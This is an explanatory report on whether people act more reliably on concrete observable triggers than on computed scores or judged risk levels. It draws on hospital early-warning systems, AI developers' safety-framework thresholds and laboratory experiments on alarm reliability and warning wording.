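# Whether concrete triggers get acted on more reliably than risk levels

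## Three ways to write a trigger

Hospitals, airlines, banks and AI companies write rules in advance for when someone must call for help, raise an alarm or stop. The condition that calls for action under such a rule is a trigger. For example, a nurse calls the emergency team if a patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) drops below 90. A trigger can be a concrete event that anyone present could see, or a level of risk. The question is whether people act more reliably on the concrete kind, and how much of any difference comes from the wording. False alarms, the downsides of acting and the choice of who decides could all matter as much.

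A "level of risk" can be either a computed score or a judged level, so this report distinguishes three kinds of trigger. An observable trigger is a single thing that somebody can see or measure directly, such as a pulse over 130, or an AI model reaching the internet during a test that should have kept it offline. A computed score is a number that staff or software work out from several observations by a fixed rule, with action required above a set total. A judged level is a category of risk or capability, such as "High" or "Critical", that people assign after weighing evidence.

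### From condition to action

For a trigger to help, someone must observe the sign, someone must recognise that it meets the trigger, someone must report it to people with the skill or authority to deal with it, and those people must respond. In hospitals, the ward staff who spot the problem and call for help are usually called the "afferent limb", and the team that comes is called the "efferent limb" (Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi, 2010, *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care*). Reporting is listed separately from recognition because a nurse can know that a patient meets the criteria and still not call. When a patient meets the written criteria and staff call late or not at all, this is known as a failure to call. In one trial across 23 hospitals, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who qualified.

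The kind of trigger mostly changes the recognition step. With an observable trigger, observing and recognising are nearly the same act. A nurse who reads 88 on the monitor and remembers that the limit is 90 has done both. With a computed score, someone has to take a full set of readings, convert each into points, add them up and check a second table to see what the total requires. Software can do the sums, but only after somebody has entered the readings. With a judged level, most of the work is recognition, because people have to run tests, interpret them and agree on a category before they have anything to report.

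### Calling on a single sign

Hospitals offer the best-studied examples of the first two kinds. A rapid response team, or medical emergency team, is a group of clinicians with intensive-care skills who go to a patient on an ordinary ward before the heart or breathing stops. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first one in 1990, according to *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards* (Basic and Ní Chróinín, 2023). The case for such teams is based on the finding that warning signs appear before almost all of these emergencies, six to eight hours ahead on average, so there is usually time to act if somebody calls the team.

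Many hospitals tell staff to call on any one sign from a list. In the version that Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi give, the signs are:

- a heart rate below 40 or above 130
- a systolic pressure below 90 or above 200
- a breathing rate below 8 or above 30
- an oxygen saturation below 90% despite extra oxygen
- a sudden fall in consciousness
- very low urine output
- repeated or prolonged seizures

The limits differ a little between hospitals (some put the upper heart rate at 140), but everywhere one sign is enough to justify a call, whatever else is true of the patient. *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service* gives the reasons for the first call to 7,936 patients, and 89% of those calls rested on a single criterion. The most common was a systolic pressure of 90 or less, which alone accounted for 31% of the patients.

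These lists also leave room for judgement. Most include a "worried" criterion, which lets staff call the team if they are concerned about a patient whose readings are all within limits. Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi defend it by arguing that the measured criteria miss many patients at risk. Doctors can also change the limits for individual patients. The current policy in New South Wales, NSW Health's *Recognition and management of patients who are deteriorating* (2025), lets the senior clinician responsible alter a patient's calling criteria for up to 12 hours while a treatment takes effect, or for the whole stay if a chronic illness keeps the readings abnormal.

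### Adding the signs up

British hospitals mostly use a computed score. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, published the National Early Warning Score in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. England's health service made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019. Under the College's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff measure six signs, give each one 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, for a maximum total of 20.

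| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or less; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | | Oxygen | |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
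| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

(A separate oxygen scale applies to patients, usually with chronic lung disease, whose doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92%.)

The total then determines how often staff check the patient and who has to come.

| NEWS2 result | Risk label | Checks | Who must act |
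|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | At least every 12 hours | Ward staff continue as normal |
| 1–4 | Low | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any one sign | Low–medium | At least hourly | The nurse informs the ward's medical team, who review the patient and decide |
| 5–6 | Medium | At least hourly | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests urgent assessment by a clinician competent in acute illness |
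| 7 or more | High | Continuous | The nurse informs a doctor of at least specialist registrar grade; a team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

Escalating here means passing the patient to people with more skill or authority. The upper rows of the table leave much to the nurse's judgment, since a score of 1–4 only requires the nurse to consider escalating. A score of 5 or more requires an urgent call to someone specific.

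NEWS2 also includes an observable trigger, in the row for a single sign scoring 3. The 2012 version ranked that row equal with a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians demoted it after an analysis of a large patient dataset suggested that escalating on any single 3 would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more of the bad outcomes. The College also objects to relying on extreme signs alone because a patient can reach a total of 12 without having one. Two points each for breathing rate, saturation, extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature make 12, and a patient with those readings may well be dying.

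Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* that NEWS2 does not estimate absolute risk. A higher total means a sicker patient, but a total of 7 is not a probability, and the word "High" beside it is the name for a band of totals. The score therefore differs from a risk threshold in the strict sense, which specifies the likelihood and size of harm that is too much.

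### Two patients, two answers

Suppose Patient A is alert and breathing ordinary air, with the readings below. The table shows the NEWS2 points alongside the usual limits for calling an emergency team. The last column gives the milder limits that New South Wales hospitals use for a "clinical review", the lower step of a two-step system.

| Patient A | Reading | NEWS2 points | Usual emergency-team limits | New South Wales clinical review |
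|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 | 2 | Below 8 or above 30: not met | 5–10 or 25–30: not met |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% on air | 1 | Below 90% despite oxygen: not met | 90–95%: met |
| Systolic pressure | 108 | 1 | Below 90 or above 200: not met | 90–100 or 180–200: not met |
| Pulse | 115 | 2 | Below 40 or above 130: not met | 40–50 or 120–140: not met |
| Temperature | 38.4 | 1 | No limit | Below 35.5 or above 38.5: not met |
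| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Sudden fall: not met | New confusion or reduced alertness: not met |
| Total | | 7 | No call | One review |

Patient A has five signs that are each somewhat abnormal but not extreme, in a pattern that would make most doctors think of infection, and the points add up to 7. In a British hospital, a score of 7 is an emergency, and a team with critical-care skills should assess the patient. In a hospital that relies on the usual single-sign list, nobody has to come unless a nurse is worried. In New South Wales, the saturation of 95% falls just inside the review band, so one doctor, usually a junior, should arrive within 30 minutes. Patients who have only this review can still be seriously ill. Basic and Ní Chróinín followed 3,910 admissions to two wards for older patients, whose average age was 84. Of those who had a clinical review but never an emergency call, 18.5%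 died in hospital, compared with 4.7% of those who had neither.

Patient B has a systolic pressure of 88 and is otherwise normal. The pressure scores 3 and everything else scores 0, so the total is 3. Under the single-sign list, the nurse calls the emergency team, which in New South Wales means two registrars and an intensive-care nurse at the bedside within minutes. Under NEWS2, the nurse informs the ward's own doctors, who should review the patient urgently, and checks the readings every hour. Even this depends on the local response table. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the original NEWS with its own table, under which a 3 in one sign should not by itself lead to any intervention or more frequent checks.

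Real wards have many patients like B. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) calculated NEWS scores for the patients in 182 emergency calls that staff at a federal hospital near Chicago had made on single signs. Only 10 reached 7, and 158 scored between 0 and 4. Of the 58 patients who went on to intensive care, 46 were in that low band. The comparison is biased towards single signs. It includes only patients for whom a single sign had already prompted a call, so it leaves out any Patient A whom nobody called about. Nearly half of the signs, including staff concern, have no equivalent in NEWS. The researchers also seem to have counted points only for the signs behind each call, which would leave out the milder abnormalities that a total is meant to include.

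The two patients show why response rates to the two kinds of trigger are hard to compare. A single-sign list and a total score select different people and lead to calls to different responders. If nurses at one hospital act on 80% of low blood pressures and nurses at another act on 50% of high totals, the gap could come from the form of the trigger, but it could just as easily come from how ill the patients looked or how much trouble it was to make the call.

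### When people have to judge the level

Judged levels come mostly from AI companies, in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. In these, a developer of the most capable models sets out how it will test them for severe dangers and which safeguards it will add as they grow more capable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published a framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that require stronger safeguards once a model has them, such as tighter security against theft or limits on its release. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. The frameworks began as voluntary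 promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and to describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds.

Most of these thresholds require judgement. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, and somebody has to decide what counts as meaningful. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and defends qualitative definitions as more flexible while the science is at an early stage. METR notes that xAI and Magic, by contrast, rely heavily on numerical test results, which puts their thresholds closer to a computed score.

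NEWS2 and AI companies both use the label "High", but they assign it differently, so hospital evidence doesn't carry over directly to AI companies. To place Patient A at "High", a nurse adds 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, without judging how dangerous the situation is. A colleague with the same readings and the same table gets the same 7, and when researchers in Sweden tried the score in a university hospital, they found excellent agreement between raters. Staff may disagree about whether a 7 matters for this particular patient, but they have no reason to disagree about whether the score is 7. People can disagree about whether an AI model has reached a capability threshold, and the developer, which will have to pay for the safeguards, usually makes that assessment.

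So findings about computed scores apply only partly to judged levels, and applying them requires an argument. If nurses often don't respond to a score of 7, that is evidence about reporting and responding. It might reasonably worry someone who expects an AI company to agree that its model is "High" and then delay the safeguards, but it isn't evidence about whether the company would agree in the first place. The closest thing to a judged level on a ward is probably the "worried" criterion, which is still very different because one person at the bedside makes the judgement in a moment, and that judgement can add a call but can't prevent one.

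## The theoretical case for each kind of trigger

Lawyers have argued for decades about a similar choice, between rules and standards. A rule might forbid driving faster than 65 miles per hour, while a standard might forbid driving faster than is reasonable. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) defines a rule by its "triggering facts". If those facts are present, the legal result follows, whatever else is true of the case. Under a standard, a judge applies a principle to the whole situation. In practice, the difference is a matter of degree. A speed limit that judges keep waiving works like a standard, and a duty to provide "habitable" apartments becomes more like a rule once courts treat every apartment without heat as a breach.

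An observable trigger is clearly a rule, and a judged level is close to a standard. Computed scores are harder to classify. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates when a law gets its content (before people act or afterwards) from how complex it is. On that view, NEWS2 is a complicated rule, since a nurse who adds up the points has nothing to judge. So arguments about vagueness count against judged levels, but hardly at all against scores. If staff respond less to a score than to a single sign, there must be another explanation, such as the work of calculating the score or the number of false alarms.

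### Less to interpret, and easier to check

The main argument for observable triggers goes as follows:

1. The people who decide whether a condition holds often have to pay for the response, in money, effort or embarrassment.
2. People tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour.
3. An observable trigger leaves little to interpret, and a judged level leaves a lot.
4. So people will recognise an observable trigger sooner, and will less often talk themselves out of it.

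To support the second premise, Korobkin cites experiments in which everyone read the same facts about a lawsuit. Participants playing the plaintiff and those playing the defendant each thought the facts favoured their own side. Korobkin expects drivers to show the same bias when judging whether their own speed is reasonable. If the argument is right, people who would lose something by acting should disagree with people who wouldn't far more about judged levels than about observable triggers, even when both groups see the same evidence.

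The argument is mostly about recognizing when a trigger has been met. It gives no reason to think that a nurse who knows the pressure is 88 will make the call, although psychologists find that people follow through more often when they have planned a specific act for a specific cue. Vagueness can also make people more careful than necessary. Korobkin notes that cautious people stay well clear of a legal line when they don't know where it is, so a vague speed law makes some drivers go slower than they need to. A vague trigger may lead nurses to call early if they fear missing a dying patient, or late if they fear irritating a doctor.

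People are more likely to do their duty if somebody else can tell when they haven't, and a breach of an observable trigger is easy to spot. For example, a chart might show a pressure of 88 at 02:10 and no call until 05:00. Korobkin makes the same point about courts, where mistakes in applying a rule are more obvious than mistakes in applying a standard, and so easier to correct on appeal. Breaches are much harder for outsiders to spot in AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on their own private tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

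This argument holds only if an outsider checks the records and can act on what they find. If it is right, observable triggers should have a large advantage where auditors or regulators read the records, and little or none where nobody does.

### Tripwires that nobody can see

In AI policy, Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks, made the case for fixing conditions early in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about the future can both accept such a promise, because those who expect dangerous AI next year think it will bring strong safeguards soon, while those who never expect dangerous AI think it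 will require little more than some testing. The company also finds out early what it will need to build, and can hire for it.

All of this is an argument for deciding in advance, and it works for judged levels as well. To favour observable triggers in particular, it needs the further premise that people can tell when the "if" has come true. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six "tripwire capabilities", and here the word means a dangerous ability, which may be quite hard to see. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) The six are:

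- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a modest state programme to develop far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper
- raising a modest state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself

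Most of these cannot be observed directly. For the weapons adviser, the Carnegie primer suggests imagining someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and asking whether the model gives that person a better than 10% chance of success. An experiment could settle the matter by recruiting such people, giving half of them the model and seeing who manages to release a weapon, but nobody can run it, so evaluators use substitutes. In the expensive ones, volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, and in the cheap ones, the model answers biology questions.

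Simple tests are useful while models fail them, because a model that fails one is far from the tripwire on almost any reading of it. Once models pass, the tests can't show whether they have reached the tripwire, and phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leave a lot of room to argue about what would. Karnofsky proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passes, the company should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly. Companies can also leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the capability in tests, because, according to the primer, testing will probably never rule the capability out completely.

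With these additions, an approach that Karnofsky reassessed in 2026 comes closer to an observable trigger. It also implies that disputes and delays should be worst after models pass the easy tests but before anyone has run the hard ones.

Anterola and colleagues give an example of a more fully observable trigger for AI. Under their lowest threshold for hacking, a model triggers stronger safeguards if it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model completed the attack before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues chose a yes-or-no condition partly because it is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to defend.

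Even this trigger depends on details that somebody has to fix beforehand. Performance keeps improving as the model is allowed more tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), so a model that fails every time at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. The number of attempts also matters, because a single success in any number of attempts satisfies the proposed statistical test, a lower confidence bound above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

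### Why use levels of risk at all

The case for risk levels is that a single sign, such as low blood pressure, is only a proxy for the harm that matters. Korobkin describes the resulting errors as overinclusion and underinclusion, because a rule written in advance will catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A measure that tracks the harm itself should produce fewer of both errors.

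Scores can also combine weak signs. Suppose 20 patients in every 1,000 are deteriorating, so each patient's odds are 1 to 49, and each of five mild abnormalities is twice as common in the deteriorating patients. One abnormality doubles the odds to 2 to 49, about a 4% chance, which would hardly justify an emergency call. If the five occur independently, a patient with all of them has odds of 32 to 49, or about 40%. Real signs tend to occur together (a fever raises the pulse), so the true figure would be lower, but the same reasoning is behind giving Patient A a 7. By this reasoning, a total score should catch more of the true cases than a list of single signs for the same number of alarms.

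Rules can also fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to require one year and well worth requiring the next. A rule about the device goes out of date, whereas a duty to take worthwhile precautions doesn't. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules for AI are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles and adding rules as knowledge improves. Because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies interpret the principles. If they are right, observable triggers should miss more cases as they age, and this should happen much faster in AI than in medicine, where the limits for a dangerous pulse change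 very little.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for risk thresholds in the strict sense, which state both the likelihood and the size of a harm. Other industries already have them. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

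Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company treat hacking and biological weapons consistently. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what the models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them.

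So they propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how a capability could lead to harm, finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and makes that level the capability threshold. Staff deciding what to do with a particular model mainly test its capabilities. They also consider risk estimates, but these don't determine the decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's brief, also treats capability thresholds as a workable compromise, but doesn't settle how to determine that a model has crossed one.

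Koessler and colleagues also argue that risk thresholds help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates. That is plausible, but their comparison is with a company that estimates risk and sets no limit, so it gives no reason to expect a risk threshold to produce more action than an observable trigger would. The arguments for risk levels are mostly about detecting the right cases, while those for observable triggers mostly concern what people do after detecting one.

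### Getting round a trigger

People can evade an observable trigger while following its exact wording. In Korobkin's example, a town bans noise above 100 decibels after 10 p.m., and a partygoer plays a stereo at 99 decibels beside a neighbour's open window. Ward staff could retake a blood pressure reading of 89 until the monitor shows 91. An AI company could stop a test just short of the token budget at which it expects the model to succeed. Anterola and colleagues make the budget part of the trigger for this reason.

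Companies usually evade a limit on a computed score by changing the model that produces it, as banks have done with limits on trading risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that uncertainty about the risk makes those estimates look reasonable. They suggest using outside assessors, or having each assessor estimate only one step of the path to harm, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate.

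Anterola and colleagues' own model of harm from AI-assisted hacking gives an idea of how much room a developer has to meet a risk limit by choosing a favorable estimate. The model multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage from each success, using inputs that they describe as illustrative. The result scales with the estimated yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide, which they put at $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On the central figure, a developer that wants to keep the added harm below $1 billion must cut exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would bring. By simple proportion, the limit becomes 7.5% at the bottom of the range and 0.75% at the top. A developer whose safeguards cut exposure to 5% is far over the limit on the central estimate, but it can pass by using the low one, without improving its safeguards.

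A numerical threshold doesn't solve this if nobody has settled how to measure it. Anthropic's framework, for instance, defined quite precisely how large an acceleration in AI progress would count as "dramatic". But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic only 25% for quantitative thresholds, partly because the company didn't say how it would measure the acceleration.

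If people game an observable trigger, readings should pile up just on the safe side of the threshold. Gaming a score should instead show up as changes to the scoring method, clustered around times when the result nears the limit.

### When catching fewer cases helps more patients

False alarms could produce a gap in response rates even if wording had no effect. Suppose staff make 1,000 checks, and 20 of them involve a patient who is deteriorating. The invented figures below compare a loose trigger, which goes off easily, with a strict one.

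| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| True cases caught | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False alarms | 98 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 14% | 33% |
| Share of alarms that staff answer in time | 40% | 90% |
| True cases answered in time | about 6 | 9 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, which is 16 out of 114 for the loose trigger and 10 out of 30 for the strict one. The last row is the number of true cases caught multiplied by the share of alarms that staff answer, which assumes that staff can't tell true alarms from false ones. The strict trigger misses six more patients than the loose one, but more patients get help because staff have learned that its alarms are worth answering and so answer a larger share of them.

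The result depends heavily on the response rates. The loose trigger catches 1.6 times as many true cases, so the strict one leads to more timely responses only if staff answer its alarms at more than 1.6 times the rate. If staff answered 60% of the loose alarms, the loose trigger would lead to more timely responses, between 9 and 10. If every alarm brought a team automatically, the loose trigger would lead to 16 timely responses and the strict one to 10, but teams would make 114 visits instead of 30.

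The strict trigger in the table could be either a score or an observable sign. A hospital can make a score strict by requiring a total of 9, or make a single sign loose by requiring a call for every pulse over 100. If false alarms explain the difference, response rates should follow a trigger's predictive value regardless of its form, and observable triggers should have no advantage over scores with the same predictive value.

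### What a fair test must hold equal

A fair comparison therefore has to use triggers that have the same rate of false alarms and require responses that are equally hard to carry out. Depending on the hospital, Patient B's nurse either calls an emergency team or informs the ward's own doctors, and the nurse might reasonably find one much easier than the other. In AI the difference in difficulty can be far larger, since one trigger might require an extra test and another a delay to a major release.

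Who decides also affects whether a trigger gets acted on. A nurse who can call the team alone has one less step to complete than a nurse who needs a doctor's agreement, and a company that assesses its own model has more reason to find it safe than an outside evaluator does. If a study compares a single sign that any nurse can act on with a risk level that a committee has to declare, it can't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the committee.

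The cleanest test would use one set of alarms about the same patients and randomly vary only the message, so that some staff read "systolic pressure 88" and others read "high risk". The same people would have to take the same action, and the response would have to start the same way for both messages. If software pages the team about a low pressure but a nurse has to phone about a high score, the low pressure will get more responses whatever the wording.

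## Laboratory experiments on warnings and their wording

No experiment seems to have tested exactly whether people act more reliably on concrete triggers than on risk levels. Several come close, and others show how much people's responses depend on things besides wording. Most of the participants were students playing for small sums, who didn't have to worry about losing a patient or annoying a senior doctor.

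### Answering alarms about as often as they are true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered a share of the alarms close to the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

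Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for the true alarms answered, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for the false ones ignored). This calculation treats a missed emergency and a wasted trip as equally bad. Hospitals consider a missed emergency worse, which strengthens the case for answering every alarm on a ward.

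Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked at individual responses as well as averages. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, which the students couldn't inspect. In every condition, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and went off for 40% of the sound ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from roughly 5% to roughly 80%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. After a practice round, the researchers told the students exactly how reliable the alarms were.

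By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were. This again looks like probability matching, but individual students behaved very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was quite sensible when most were false, since answering a false alarm lost as many points as ignoring a true one. The students with the least reliable alarms also got more of their sums done.

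Every student saw the same red light and the same message, that the molecular weight was too high. Response rates still ranged from 16% to nearly 100%, although the warning was about as plain as a warning can be. False alarms can therefore produce a very large gap in response rates even when the wording is the same. The individual results also matter when reading hospital averages. If staff answer 50% of alarms, every nurse may be answering half of them, or half the nurses may be answering none, and a hospital would need to address each problem differently.

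Participants ignored far fewer true alarms in the later experiments, where they could look at the raw data for a container before deciding how to respond. This held even when checking took more effort, although the effect depended on how much other work they had. A nurse can usually walk over and look at the patient, so experiments without a way to check probably exaggerate how readily staff would dismiss an alarm, at least on a quiet shift.

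### Grading the alarm

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm has at least two warning levels to distinguish a probable problem from a possible one. The idea dates from 1988, when its inventors tried it on only four people.

A larger experiment used a version of the same simulated chemical plant, with 60 participants in four groups. Two groups had a yes-or-no alarm that went off for 68 containers in every 100. The other two had a system that went off equally often but gave 16 red alarms ("too high") and 52 amber warnings ("possibly too high"). Fourteen of the 16 red alarms were true. Only one of the two groups with each system could check the containers.

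| | Yes-or-no alarm | Graded: red alarm | Graded: amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on, when checking was impossible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted on without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions when they couldn't check the alarms. When they could, people made equally few mistakes with either system, but those with the graded one got more of their other work done because they didn't stop to check every red alarm.

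A level of risk can therefore prompt more action than a plain alarm, provided that it is the top level and nearly always right. But the wording wasn't the only difference between the groups, because people could also tell from the colours which alarms to believe, and the yes-or-no group never had that information. People who saw graded alarms also still tended to ignore some of them, but at the amber level. That is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on a prompt response to a middle level, such as a NEWS2 total of 5 or 6. It may also be a bad sign for AI safeguards that a company has to apply because it can't rule out a danger, since "possibly too high" is a similar message to an amber alarm.

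The benefit of grading warnings isn't well established either. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a three-level system was no better than a two-level one in a simulated aviation task. But their levels reflected the distance between aircraft rather than how likely the alarm was to be true, so people couldn't use them in the same way to decide which alarms to believe.

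### Adding a number to the warning

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found that adding a risk figure to a warning improved decisions, which suggests that people use such figures even when they also have a clear instruction. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. All of them saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature, and most also got a computer's advice on whether to salt. Some of those who got advice also saw the probability of freezing.

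LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiment in more detail. The analysis covers 354 students, who each made 60 decisions. Salting cost an imaginary $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The computer advised salting once that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. A control group got only the temperature forecast.

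In the table, a compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice no more often than the control group, who never saw it. The figures for missed freezes are calculated from LeClerc's counts of freezing nights and correct warnings.

| Computer advises salting at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
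|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Across the four settings, students who saw the probability trusted the forecasts more, followed the advice more often and made better decisions. At the 20% setting, where the advice was best, their decisions cost an expected $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for students who saw only the advice. Always following the advice would have cost $920, so showing the probability eliminated a bit under half of the excess cost. Average trust at that setting was 2.8 on a six-point scale for students who saw the probability and 2.4 for those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

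Cutting false alarms had much less effect. Without a probability, moving from the 20% setting to the 30% one made no measurable difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. This is consistent with the chemical-plant results, because the false-alarm rate barely changed. Even at the strictest setting, warnings were wrong more than half the time, whereas Manzey and colleagues compared alarms that were wrong 90% of the time with alarms that were right 90% of the time. The strictest setting also missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and students may have stopped following the advice because of those misses.

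This is serious evidence against the view that people tune out risk figures, but an earlier experiment in LeClerc's dissertation found an important exception. The penalty was $6,000, so salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. On nights when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature. They apparently thought an unlikely event wasn't worth paying to prevent, even though the possible loss was large enough to justify it. Rare disasters also combine a low probability with a large loss, so telling people that the chance is 2% could dissuade them from taking a worthwhile precaution. A rule that names an observable sign avoids this problem because people don't have to judge whether the probability is high enough to act on.

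### Advice or probability

The road-salting experiment added the number to advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested the two separately and together. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students could either pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Some students knew only that average, some saw the exact chance for the round, some saw advice to pay or to take the risk, and some saw both the exact chance and the advice. The researchers based the advice on the same probability, so the advice and the number were equally accurate.

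For half of the students, paying cost 75 tokens, so it was worth paying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. Without further information, a sensible person would always take the risk. Acting on a warning therefore meant doing something expensive that these students wouldn't normally do, as acting on most triggers does for hospital staff and companies.

| What students saw | Paid when paying was best | Took the risk when that was best |
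|---|---|---|
| The 50% average only | 22% | 77% |
| Advice | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Advice and probability | 82% | 83% |

The large gap between 62% and 88% doesn't come from numbers simply making people cautious. The price for the other students was only 25 tokens, so their usual choice was to pay rather than take the risk. When taking the risk was the right choice, they took it 68% of the time with advice and 94% of the time with a probability. Advice worked better when it told people to make their usual choice, and numbers worked better when the situation called for a different one.

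Bolton and Katok trace much of this to false alarms. As students saw more forecasts turn out wrong, they became less willing to depart from their usual choice, especially if they had only advice. The researchers think this is because advice sounds certain, so people count it as a mistake when the loss doesn't happen, while a forecast of an 80% chance allows for that outcome. In a follow-up with 118 students, the researchers told some of them how they had calculated the advice, but this did little to make up for the missing probability.

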